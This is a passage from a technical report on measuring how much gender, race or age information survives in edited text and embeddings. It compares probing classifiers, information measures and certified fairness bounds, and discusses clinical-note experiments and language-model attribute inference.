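The discrepancy can be much larger. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) tested a published method on census data. Attribute classifiers of the kind used during training were 50.00% accurate on the method's representations, but an attacker reached 85.18% after a simple preprocessing step.

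In both experiments, researchers had optimised the representation against a particular classifier, which is likely to make that classifier's score misleadingly low. Deleting words from a fixed list carries less of this risk, but an editor who keeps changing the texts until one probe's score drops is doing something similar by hand. Feldman and colleagues observe that a better classifier is a more sensitive detector. A collection that passed with 2021 models may therefore fail with later ones.

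### Information in the text, usable information and information found

A probe may fail to predict the attribute because the text contains no information about it, because that kind of probe cannot extract the information, or because training went badly. Three quantities distinguish these possibilities.

Mutual information is how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the attribute, usually measured in bits. If the two groups are the same size, the uncertainty about someone's gender without the text is 1 bit. In the example with three kinds of appraisal, knowing the kind lowers it to about 0.957 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.043 bits. Mutual information is 0 exactly when the two groups' texts have the same distribution, which is also when the total variation distance is 0.

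Usable information, or V-information, measures what a given family of models can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it for a family *V*, such as all the models one could get by fine-tuning BERT:

$$I_V = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right] - \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

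*f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that model *f* assigns to the true attribute *y* after receiving text *x*, and ∅ stands for no text. The negative logarithm is a penalty that grows as this probability shrinks. 𝔼 is the average over people, and "inf" is the lowest average penalty that any model in the family can reach. Usable information is therefore how much the text reduces this lowest average penalty. Every family must include models that ignore the text, so usable information cannot be negative. If the family contains every conceivable model, usable information equals mutual information.

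The last quantity is the information that one trained model extracted, and a probe's score measures only this. It can be less than the usable information if the model had too little training data or the analyst stopped training too early.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual and usable information with RSA, a standard encryption method. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted text and the public key, so the encrypted text and key together have the same mutual information with any label as the plain text does. An ordinary language model, however, can extract almost nothing from the encrypted version. Suppose a company encrypted the unedited appraisals, from which a classifier could predict gender with 98% accuracy. A probe would then be right about half the time, which might mislead an analyst into thinking the gender information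 was gone. The total variation distance would not have changed, and a program with the decryption key could still produce a group gap of at least 0.96.

Ordinary text can contain information about a protected attribute that a simple classifier can't detect. For example, two words might each occur in half of the patient notes about women and half of those about men. In the notes about women, the words always occur together or not at all, while each note about men contains exactly one of them. Logistic regression, which learns one weight per word, would give every note a probability of one half because neither word favours either group. A model that can combine words would be right every time. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form has high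 total information but low usable information.

Linear concept erasure deliberately alters embeddings so that no linear probe can predict the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that a linear probe fitted as well as possible to the erased data must then score exactly 0.5 (chance) on those data. Because the procedure guarantees this score, it is no evidence about nonlinear models, which may still recover the attribute.

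Processing can also make information easier to use. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the concept of usable information to test datasets, gives the example that models learn more easily from embeddings than from short word sequences, although the embeddings contain no new information. The score for predicting gender may therefore rise after a change of format that adds no information about gender.

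A weak probe can still support a limited conclusion. The proof by Madras and colleagues requires only that the attribute classifier could have copied the downstream classifier. If both come from the same family, and the family also allows their answers to be swapped, then the family's best attribute classifier limits the gap of every classifier in it. A hospital that will only use fine-tuned BERT models needs to consider just what such models can extract, though it still has to find the best attribute classifier among them. If the hospital later buys a larger model, the conclusion no longer applies.

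Related results hold for log-linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves, under certain assumptions, that if no such model can recover the attribute from a representation, the predictions of a two-way log-linear classifier trained on that representation cannot leak it. The paper still recommends extreme care in relying on this result, even when the downstream classifier is log-linear.

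### Methods that guarantee an upper limit

A few methods avoid the search for a good attribute classifier. One of them, Fair Normalizing Flows by Balunović and colleagues, calculates the best classifier directly. The best classifier guesses the group in which an input is more common, so calculating it only requires knowing how common each input is in each group. The method trains two networks, one per group, to turn people's data into representations that look alike across the groups. The networks are normalizing flows, whose transformations are exactly reversible, so one can calculate how common each representation is from how common the inputs were. On the census data, the calculated limit on any attribute classifier's accuracy was 61.12%, and the strongest attack reached 59.56%. Accuracy at predicting income, the useful task, was 84.43%, compared with about 86% for the methods that gave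 no guarantee.

The guarantee depends on knowing the distribution of the inputs. Balunović and colleagues had to estimate that distribution, which was feasible because their tables had few columns.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for this estimate. It uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation, much like the three kinds of appraisal above. It then counts the members of each group in each cell, allows for sampling error, and calculates a limit on the gap that holds with 95% confidence for every possible classifier that uses these representations. In one test on health data, a classifier had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, and the limit was 39.1. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below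 the limit. However, the limit can be far above the measured gap. When they reused representations for five other predictions and kept the measured gap to 20 points or less, the limits ranged from 48 to 73 points.

FRG, the method in Luo, Wang and colleagues' *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), lets the user choose the limit and the confidence level. It trains an attribute classifier on one part of the data and measures the classifier's gap on held-out data. If the upper end of the confidence interval exceeds the chosen limit, FRG returns "No Solution Found". In the paper's experiments, FRG kept the gap within the limit at least 90% of the time, as intended, while FARE's certified limits were often several times larger than the one requested. But the guarantee assumes the best possible attribute classifier, which Luo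 and colleagues approximate with a trained model. The procedure deals rigorously with sampling error, but a stronger classifier might still find a larger gap.

All three teams tested their methods on tables, and raw text is much harder. Almost every patient note is unique, so almost every note would appear in only one group. A total variation distance estimated by counting notes would therefore be close to 1 even if the notes contained no trace of gender. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so it could supply estimates of the distributions that Fair Normalizing Flows needs. But the guarantee would then depend on how far those estimates are from the true probabilities, and Balunović and colleagues say that this error is often intractable to calculate even for their tables.

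A hospital could instead sort its notes into a few hundred cells and certify those with FARE. The certificate would cover only the cells, so the hospital would have to withhold the text and release just each patient's cell number. No classifier could then predict a diagnosis that depended on differences between notes in the same cell.

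## Why predicting the attribute is an artificial extreme case

A hospital does not need a classifier to guess patients' genders from their notes, because its records already list each patient's gender. Minot and colleagues therefore called gender classification unrealistic and used it as an extreme case to indicate how much gender information other classifiers could pick up.

Predicting gender is an extreme case because training adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. If the labels are genders, every word that distinguishes women's notes from men's improves the match, but if the labels are diagnoses, a gendered word improves it only when gender helps to predict the diagnosis. No other task rewards the use of gender signals as strongly, so the gender score is close to a worst case for models of the same kind. The score can therefore put an upper limit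 on the group gap of classifiers that nobody has built yet, but a hospital cannot learn from it how much gender information its actual diagnosis classifier uses.

### Four claims about one word

Suppose an editor deletes all pronouns and titles from a nursing note, but the phrase "husband at bedside overnight" remains. "Husband" was the fourth most gendered word in the intensive-care records. Four claims about the word are easy to confuse, and each requires different evidence.

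| Claim | What it means for "husband" | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The word is more common in women's notes | Word counts for each group |
| A classifier can recover it | A model trained on the notes can use the word to predict gender | The score of an attribute classifier |
| A downstream model uses it | A model that predicts heart disease gives a different answer because the word suggests a woman | Predictions for the same note with and without the cue |
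| Its use causes harm | The different answer is worse for the patient, such as a missed diagnosis | Errors or outcomes in each group |

A classifier can fail to recover information that is present in the text. Minot and colleagues deleted 20 hand-picked gendered words from a smaller set of notes and fine-tuned BERT to predict gender from the rest. Its MCC was -0.06 (chance level) after one epoch and 0.88 after ten, with only the length of training changed.

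A model may also show no sign of using an attribute that anyone could recover. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 language models, in 24 configurations, descriptions of patients in pain. They presented each case under eight identities, combining four races with two sexes, and either stated the identity or suggested it through a name. Human clinicians tend to undertreat the pain of minority patients, so a model trained on human writing might do the same. But none of 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. On 50 cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

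The evidence on opioids is weaker. In a first experiment with four models and six cases, Young and Matthews could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. The models did respond slightly to the stated identity, rating Black patients' pain higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 configurations, typically by a few hundredths of a point. The prompts required short answers in a fixed format, and longer answers might have revealed more.

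In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features of Google's Gemma-2-9B. This reduced the model's racial and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names. Recognition and biased use were therefore partly separable in this model, though switching off some features in tasks about education increased the bias.

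A model can use gender without harming anyone. In the intensive-care database, about 20% of the women and 10% of the men had a urinary tract infection. A classifier that raised its risk estimate when a note contained "husband" would be using gender, and its predictions would probably improve. It would cause harm if it relied on the word so heavily that it missed infections in men.

Triage, which decides which patients a hospital treats first, is a more worrying case. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models in emergency departments, reports on an earlier study that used a language model to compare identical cases presented as male and as female, drawing on more than 150,000 admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital. The female versions received a less severe score about 2.1% more often. Only the stated gender differed, so it must have affected the scores. A less severe score can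 mean a longer wait, so harm is likely, though the figure does not measure patient outcomes.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In each of two Gemma models, they found one internal feature that helped predict whether a patient was Black or White. The AUROC was 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The feature was active on "African American", but also on cocaine use and incarceration.

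They then artificially amplified the feature while each model judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Amplifying the corresponding feature for White patients changed the share by less than 10 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race, so a doctor could not have detected the effect by reading them. Amplification is also an extreme case. It shows that the models contain a harmful association, but not how often that association changes their answers to unaltered notes.

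### How much an ordinary task picks up

In their 2018 experiments on tweets, Elazar and Goldberg compared the extreme task with two ordinary ones. One was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, judged by emoji that they had removed from the text. The other was to predict whether the tweet mentioned another user. They trained a small neural network on one of these tasks, froze it, and trained a classifier to predict the attribute from its internal representation. For comparison, they trained a network of the same kind to predict the attribute directly.

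The table shows each attribute classifier's accuracy, where chance is 50%. In the balanced data, both answers to the ordinary task were equally common in both demographic groups. In the correlated data, one group accounted for 80% of the tweets with one answer and 20% of the tweets with the other.

| Attribute | Ordinary task | Trained directly for the attribute | From the ordinary model, balanced data | From the ordinary model, correlated data |
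|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Sentiment | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Race | Mention | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Gender | Mention | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Age | Mention | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

With balanced data, an author's race did not help to predict sentiment, so training did not select for racial signals. Some race information remained in the representation anyway, probably because the two groups used different words and the network had to represent words to judge sentiment.

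In the correlated data, race was evidence of sentiment. A program that ignored the mood of a tweet, guessed the author's race with 83.9% accuracy, and always answered with the more common sentiment for that race would be right about 70% of the time (0.839 × 0.8 + 0.161 × 0.2), if its errors about race were unrelated to sentiment. The sentiment model trained on balanced data was right only 67.4% of the time. Race was therefore at least as useful for predicting sentiment as the tweet's emotional content, and training on the correlated data led the model to encode more information about race. Sentiment accuracy rose to 79.5%, and the accuracy of predicting race from the representation rose by nine points.

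The result for age barely changed. By the same calculation, a program that relies on guessed age would be about 59% accurate, while the mention model was already 74.7% accurate on balanced data. A classifier uses an attribute to the extent that it adds to the other evidence in the text, and weak guesses about age added little.

The attribute classifiers could recover demographic information that the ordinary models had retained, but this does not establish that the models' final predictions depended on it. Elazar and Goldberg thought such dependence was likely but did not test it separately. They balanced the attribute classifiers' data because otherwise a classifier could have guessed race from sentiment and appeared to find race information in the model.

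The race labels also came partly from language, because the creators of the tweet collection inferred them from each author's location and words. Elazar and Goldberg kept only the labels with more than 80% confidence. A classifier trained on the words was partly reproducing that inference, so the 83.9% probably overstates how well tweets reveal race. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge that this makes the collection an extreme case. The gender and age labels depended less on the tweets, since annotators took them from names, photographs and dates on LinkedIn profiles.

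Predicting the attribute directly did not always give the highest score. Elazar and Goldberg presented the direct scores as upper bounds for their own models, but they also tested DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to choose the best of 64 emoji for a sentence. Attribute classifiers using its representation reached 84.7% for race, 67.2% for gender and 67.1% for age, exceeding the direct scores for race and age. DeepMoji had far more training data, and some emoji are more common in one group than another, so a direct score is an upper bound only for models with similar training.

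### When someone wants the prediction

Outside a hospital, people often do want to infer attributes from text. Researchers call this author profiling, and *Beyond PII* (2025) describes it as a long-standing area of language processing in which large language models have improved both accuracy and scale. OpenAI uses related methods to automatically move users it estimates to be under 18 into a version of ChatGPT with extra protections, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026). The signals include the topics a user often discusses, when and how often they use the chatbot, and the age of the account, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's support page. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

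Language models can now make such predictions without being trained to. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their own age, gender, religion or similar facts, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to infer each user's characteristics from the rest. They scored its guesses with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a group's members the model finds with how often it is right when it guesses that group.

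Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common gender would have scored 0.52. The country score may partly reflect place names, because the filter targeted statements about the user, not every mention of a city. Llama labelled half of the women as men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

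In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results from single conversations. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, beat always guessing the largest group on only two of seven attributes. Its F1 score (out of 100) was 58.6 for gender, against 49.8 for that baseline, but 68.4 for ethnicity, against 73.2. The amount of text probably explains part of the contrast. Zaman and Garimella found most of the gender signal in the first 5% of a history, but their volunteers averaged around a thousand messages each, so even 5% was often dozens of messages.

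Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether the conversations changed three other models' advice. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 on average between the most distinct demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of a conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did. A model can therefore use a proxy for a demographic group without identifying the group.

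Results also depend on the model and on how well a writer fits a stereotype. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, while three other models scored at or near chance (one third). When the models had to estimate ages without a list of options, the best one came within three years of the 17-year-old's age only a third of the time. Three texts are too few to establish how accurate the models are in general.

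In a fairness test, the attribute classifier stands in for other classifiers that might use the demographic information. For privacy, predicting the attribute is the actual threat. If an insurer or a stalker wants to know something about the author of an anonymous text, a correct prediction is itself the harm, even if no downstream model uses it. Wrong predictions can also do harm, as when an advertising system labels a woman as a man.

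This difference affects what counts as a successful defence. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, treat the prediction as an attack and reduce its accuracy on open models from around 50% to below 5%. Their method rewrites revealing words and appends a string of characters that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. A classifier forced to choose between two genders would be right about half the time by guessing, so a score below 5% reflects refusals, not the removal of information. An attacker who deletes the string, or trains a classifier that cannot refuse, can still use whatever signals remain in the text.

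An average score can also hide the complete exposure of a few people. Suppose one edited note in five still contains a word such as "prostate" or "hysterectomy" that reveals the patient's gender, and the other four contain no clue. A classifier would be right about all the notes with such a word and, by guessing, half of the rest, or 60% overall. Minot and colleagues obtained roughly that accuracy after their first round of deletion, but in this example a fifth of the patients would have no protection.

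## Nearest-neighbour and fine-tuned classifiers as measuring instruments

An attribute classifier's score depends on the kind of classifier as well as on the text. Minot and colleagues used two main kinds to predict gender from patient notes. One was a nearest-neighbour classifier that compared embeddings from an unmodified pretrained language model, and the other was a language model fine-tuned to predict gender. On the same unedited notes, the nearest-neighbour classifier had an MCC of 0.69 and the fine-tuned classifier 0.94.

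### How a nearest-neighbour probe works

The analyst first runs every labelled note through an unmodified model such as BERT and stores the embeddings. To predict a patient's gender from a new note, the analyst embeds it with the same model, finds the closest stored embedding, and copies the label of the note it came from. The analyst then scores the predictions by comparing them with the true labels across a set of test notes.

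BERT embeddings have 768 numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the method. Suppose four labelled notes have the embeddings in the "Model 1" column below, and a new note about a woman has the embedding (2, 8). Model 2 produces the same embeddings with the first number divided by ten, so the new note is at (0.2, 8).

| Labelled note | Patient | Model 1 | Distance to new note | Model 2 | Distance to new note |
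|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woman | (1, 5) | 3.16 | (0.1, 5) | 3.00 |
| B | Woman | (2, 9) | 1.00 | (0.2, 9) | 1.00 |
| C | Man | (6, 4) | 5.66 | (0.6, 4) | 4.02 |
| D | Man | (7, 8) | 5.00 | (0.7, 8) | 0.50 |

With Model 1, the closest note is B, so the probe correctly predicts "woman". With Model 2, the closest note is D, so the probe wrongly predicts "man". The first number in Model 2 still separates the women from the men perfectly. However, the second number, which might reflect how ill the patient is, varies much more and therefore determines which notes are close. A classifier that could learn to multiply the first number by ten would make no mistakes, but the nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to adjust.

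A high nearest-neighbour score means that the attribute already accounts for a large part of the differences between embeddings, before the model is trained to predict it. A low score means only that other differences are larger. Minot and colleagues took BERT's MCC of 0.69 as a sign that gender may be a major component of its embeddings. Clinical BERT's embeddings gave a lower MCC of 0.44. They also drew a two-dimensional map of BERT's embeddings, on which notes about women and notes about men formed visible clusters.

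A nearest-neighbour probe involves no training, so an analyst cannot stop too early or choose a bad learning rate. The analyst must still choose a distance measure and the number of neighbours. Many take a majority vote among several neighbours, so that one oddly placed note matters less. Minot and colleagues report neither their distance measure nor their number of neighbours. They do point out that BERT was not trained to judge how similar two documents are, so distances between its embeddings are a rough guide to similarity.

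### What the nearest neighbour reveals about the best possible classifier

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, proved how far the method can fall short of the best possible one. Let *R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. For two groups and an unlimited number of labelled examples, the nearest-neighbour error *E* satisfies

$$R \le E \le 2R(1-R)$$

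If the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the nearest-neighbour probe is wrong between 10% and 18% of the time.

Suppose that 80% of the notes at one point in the embedding space are about women. The best classifier always predicts "woman" there and is wrong 20% of the time. With unlimited data, the nearest labelled note lies at practically the same point, so it also has an 80% chance of being about a woman. The probe is wrong when the new note is about a woman and its neighbour is about a man (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16), or the other way round (another 0.16). Its error is therefore 0.32, which equals 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, the upper limit for an *R* of 0.2.

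The probe's error reaches the upper limit if every point in the space is equally uncertain, and is lower if the uncertainty is concentrated. Suppose 60% of the notes lie at points where the gender is certain and 40% at points where it is a coin toss. The best classifier is again wrong 20% of the time, and so is the nearest-neighbour probe, because copying a label is no worse than guessing when the odds are even. Cover and Hart showed that neither limit can be tightened, and concluded that half of the information in an unlimited sample lies in the nearest neighbour. Their proof assumed that the data follow a reasonably smooth distribution. Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gave a short proof without that condition.

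An analyst who has measured *E* can turn the formula around to estimate *R*:

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2E}}{2} \le R \le E$$

The MCC of 0.69 that Minot and colleagues obtained with BERT corresponds to an accuracy of about 84.5%, so *E* is 0.155. The square root of 1 - 0.31 is 0.83, so *R* is at least 0.085. The best possible classifier of these embeddings would therefore be between 84.5% and 91.5% accurate. If the groups are equal in size and the errors are evenly divided, the best possible MCC lies between the measured MCC and its square root. That range is 0.69 to 0.83 for BERT and 0.44 to 0.66 for Clinical BERT.

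These limits apply to the embedding, not the text, because *R* is the lowest error a classifier can achieve when its only input is the 768 numbers. The text can contain gender information that its embedding lacks. The fine-tuned probes, which work from the text and compute new embeddings as they learn, support this. They reached an MCC of 0.94 with BERT and 0.92 with Clinical BERT on the same notes, well above 0.83 and 0.66.

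The theorem also assumes unlimited data, but Minot and colleagues had about 1,300 notes. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* derives bounds for finite collections, and the upper bound includes an extra term. The 0.83 is therefore a rough figure, and the true ceiling for BERT's embeddings could be higher.

Unlimited data would also remove the blind spot in the example with Model 2. Another note about a woman would then lie almost exactly at (0.2, 8), closer than note D, and the probe would copy its label. In that case, a score at chance level would prove that the embedding contains no information about gender, because 2*R*(1 - *R*) equals 0.5 only when *R* is 0.5. But with 1,300 notes in 768 dimensions, the nearest note may be far away, and larger differences hide minor signals.

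### How a fine-tuned probe works

A fine-tuned probe begins with the same pretrained model. The analyst adds a linear layer, a small set of new weights that turns the embedding into a score for each gender. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The model computes embeddings for a few labelled notes, and the linear layer turns each one into a probability that the patient is a woman.
2. A penalty measures how far the probabilities are from the true labels.
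3. The training program calculates, for every weight in the model, whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty.
4. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

Fine-tuning adjusts BERT's roughly 110 million weights as well as the new layer, so it changes the embedding itself. In the Model 2 example, it could enlarge the first number until gender dominated. It could also make the embedding respond to a word such as "Flomax" that previously had little effect on it. A fine-tuned probe can therefore detect weak or rare cues, given enough examples and training.

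Some analysts train only part of the model. Alexander and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 66 million weights, on their recommendation letters, but trained only two of its six layers. They describe these as the first two layers in one place and the last two in another. For Llama 2, which has seven billion weights, they used low-rank adaptation. This method keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which takes far less memory.

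Several settings affect the result, including the learning rate, which determines how large each adjustment is. Alexander and colleagues tried several combinations for each model and kept the one that did best on letters outside the training set. The chosen combinations used 10 epochs for DistilBERT, 6 for RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with an improved training recipe) and 5 for Llama 2. If each batch of letters led to one adjustment, that makes about 2,250 adjustments for DistilBERT, 2,700 for RoBERTa and 9,000 for Llama 2.

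In the dissertation, Minot calls the gender score a measure of "potential bias" and defines it as depending on both the signal in the data and the algorithm's capacity to use it. Changing the training settings can therefore change the score even if the text stays the same.

### The n2c2 experiment

The smaller collection that Minot and colleagues used, n2c2, comes from a 2014 contest to build software that removes identifying details from medical records. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* reports that the collection contains 1,304 records from 296 patients.

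The researchers made a short list of obviously gendered words, such as "she", "his", "Mrs", "gentleman" and "female", and deleted them from the notes. The text gives the number as 20, but the supplementary table lists 18. They then measured how well the probes predicted gender, with the following MCCs:

| Probe | Notes | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Unedited | 0.69 | 0.44 |
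| Nearest neighbour | Listed words deleted | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned, 1 epoch | Unedited | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned, 1 epoch | Listed words deleted | -0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned, 10 epochs | Unedited | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned, 10 epochs | Listed words deleted | 0.88 | 0.56 |

After one epoch, deleting about 20 words appeared to have removed all trace of gender. But after ten epochs, BERT's MCC was 0.88, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%. Minot and colleagues concluded that their list contained some of the strongest gender signals, but that a model can still learn others after those words are deleted.

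The one-epoch and ten-epoch runs used the same notes, so the information in them cannot have changed. The difference between BERT at 0.88 and Clinical BERT at 0.56 likewise reflects the models or their training, and an analyst who wants to know how much the text reveals should use the 0.88. Minot and colleagues write that Clinical BERT shows less gender bias by their measures, but one epoch of fine-tuning on the unedited notes brought it to 0.92, almost level with BERT. Gender has less influence on the distances between Clinical BERT's embeddings, which lowers its nearest-neighbour scores, but the model can learn gender from pronouns nearly as well as BERT can.

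Because of the missing rows, the experiment has no nearest-neighbour score on the edited notes, so it can't show whether that probe would have indicated that the edit succeeded or failed. The 0.69 might have dropped to nearly 0, if pronouns accounted for most of it, or barely changed.

### Why one epoch was too short

The training settings suggest that the number of weight adjustments explains the collapse and recovery. A graphics processor can hold only a few long notes in memory at once, so Minot and colleagues processed four at a time. They accumulated the results of 12 batches before adjusting the weights, so each adjustment drew on 48 notes. Even if all 1,304 notes were in the training set, an epoch would have 326 batches and about 27 adjustments. With the contest's official training set of 790 records, there would be about 16. The ten-epoch run had roughly 160 to 270, still far fewer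 than the thousands Alexander and colleagues used.

Each adjustment is also small. Minot and colleagues do not give their learning rate, but Alexander and colleagues used 0.00002 for RoBERTa, a common value for such models. With the usual training algorithm, a weight moves by roughly that much at most in one adjustment, so 27 adjustments would shift it by about 0.0005 at most. This is enough to learn from pronouns, because they occur in nearly every note and BERT already represents the difference between "she" and "he" clearly. Other cues are scattered across fewer notes. A word that appears in 4% of the notes would be in only about two of the 48 notes used for each adjustment, and the model has to learn many such words before its guesses improve much.

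The scores near 0 do not show that the one-epoch models had learned something wrong. On the contest's 514 official test records, pure guessing would usually give an MCC between about -0.09 and 0.09, so -0.06 is unremarkable. A score of 0.00 can also arise if a model gives every note the same answer, because the MCC formula then has a zero in the denominator and software usually reports the result as 0. Clinical BERT may have done this after one epoch, but the published score is not enough to confirm it.

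The caption of the results table mentions only an edited test set, so it is unclear whether the training notes were edited too. Training on unedited notes would explain the collapse in the one-epoch score, because the model would have learned to rely on pronouns that were missing from the test notes. But ten epochs of such training would be unlikely to produce 0.88, since a model that can use pronouns gains little from learning anything else. The recovery makes more sense if the training notes were also edited, which is how Minot and colleagues interpret it.

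Researchers often run the probe on the unedited text first to check that it works. But pronouns are so easy to learn from that a probe can pass this check without being able to learn from weaker cues. The one-epoch probe would have passed, with a score of 0.94. A better check is to train for longer, or on more notes, until the score on the edited text stops rising. Minot and colleagues report only two such scores for each model, and the scores may still have been rising at ten epochs.

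### What the recovered score may rest on

The fine-tuned model may well have reached 0.88 by using plain cues that the list left out, so the score does not show that women's and men's notes differ in some subtle way. The list did not include "husband" or "wife", which came near the top of the ranking for the intensive-care notes. It also lacked "prostate", "hysterectomy", and the single letters "f" and "m" that doctors write for a patient's sex.

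Patients' names could have helped too. The contest's records contain 2,195 mentions of them, about 1.7 per record on average, and names were not on the list. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* explains that the organisers had replaced the real names with realistic invented ones instead of blanks. A realistic replacement for "Mary" is probably another woman's name. Many of the mentions may be surnames, though, which reveal nothing about gender.

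A third source is repeated records from the same patients, who have more than four each on average (1,304 records for 296 people). As with the intensive-care notes, a model could recognise a patient whose records are in both the training and test sets. This would also affect the nearest-neighbour probe, because the note closest to a patient's discharge summary is quite likely to be an earlier note about the same patient. Minot and colleagues do not describe how they divided this collection, so the size of the effect is unknown.

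The gender labels add another uncertainty. The n2c2 records have no gender field, and Minot and colleagues say they generated their own labels, but neither the 2021 version nor the dissertation explains how. If they counted pronouns, which would be an obvious method, the 0.94 on unedited notes would partly measure how well BERT reproduces the counting rule.

Wrong labels also limit the score a probe can reach. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, even a probe that always identifies the patient's true gender will agree with only 95% of them, for an MCC of about 0.90. A hand check can estimate this error. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which studies German texts written by language models, labelled each character's gender by counting gendered words and by asking Mistral Nemo, a language model. Where the two methods disagreed, the label was "unknown". Two of the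 researchers checked 240 texts by hand and found the labels 95% accurate overall, but only 77% accurate for texts labelled "unknown".

### Word counts as a probe

The simplest trained probe does not use a language model at all. It represents each note by its word counts, adjusted by a weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), which favours words that occur in few documents. In the basic version, the value of a word in a note is

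$$\text{number of occurrences} \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{number of notes}}{\text{number of notes containing the word}}\right)$$

Suppose "husband" occurs in 50 of 1,300 notes. The natural logarithm of 1,300/50 is 3.26, so the word has a value of about 6.5 in a note that contains it twice. A word that occurs in every note, as "patient" might, has a value of 0 however often it is repeated. Logistic regression multiplies each value by the word's learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the patient is a woman.

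This probe has several advantages for checking an edit. Its weights show which words most strongly suggest each gender, which helps an editor find proxies. It also accepts text of any length. The n2c2 records average 617 words, so many exceed BERT's 512-token limit even before BERT splits rare words into pieces, and a fine-tuned BERT probe may never process a mention of "hysterectomy" near the end of a record. Training is also unlikely to fail as it did for the one-epoch probes, because logistic regression has a single best set of weights that standard software can find in seconds.

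When Minot and colleagues tried dividing long notes into pieces to get around BERT's limit, they combined the predictions with a formula from earlier work on predicting hospital readmissions:

$$P = \frac{P_{max} + P_{mean}\, n/c}{1 + n/c}$$

*P* is the combined probability, *n* is the number of pieces, and *c* controls how much the average counts compared with the highest single probability. The average counts for more in longer notes because they have more pieces. For three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 and a *c* of 2, the highest is 0.9, the average is 0.6 and *P* is 0.72. Minot and colleagues used the same formula when they processed notes sentence by sentence.

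Word counts ignore the order and context of words. "Wife" suggests a male patient in "wife at bedside" but a female one in "wife and mother of two", and a model that learns a single weight for "wife" must treat both uses the same way. BERT computes a different embedding for the word in each phrase, so a fine-tuned probe can distinguish the two uses.

Minot and colleagues used this kind of word-count model to predict health conditions, but they report no gender score from it. If it had predicted gender well on the edited n2c2 notes, that would have shown, without a longer run, that the one-epoch result was a training failure.

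### Larger language models as probes

An analyst can fine-tune a large language model in the same way as BERT, or ask it to guess the attribute. Alexander and colleagues compared fine-tuned models on the same letters after replacing the explicit cues. They also used software to group the letters' sentences into 251 recurring topics, and predicted gender from the topics in each letter with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. In a further test, they combined the topics with embeddings from their fine-tuned DistilBERT.

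| Probe | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.633 | 0.573 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.610 | 0.550 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Topics only | 0.580 | 0.560 |
| Topics and DistilBERT embeddings | 0.630 | 0.580 |

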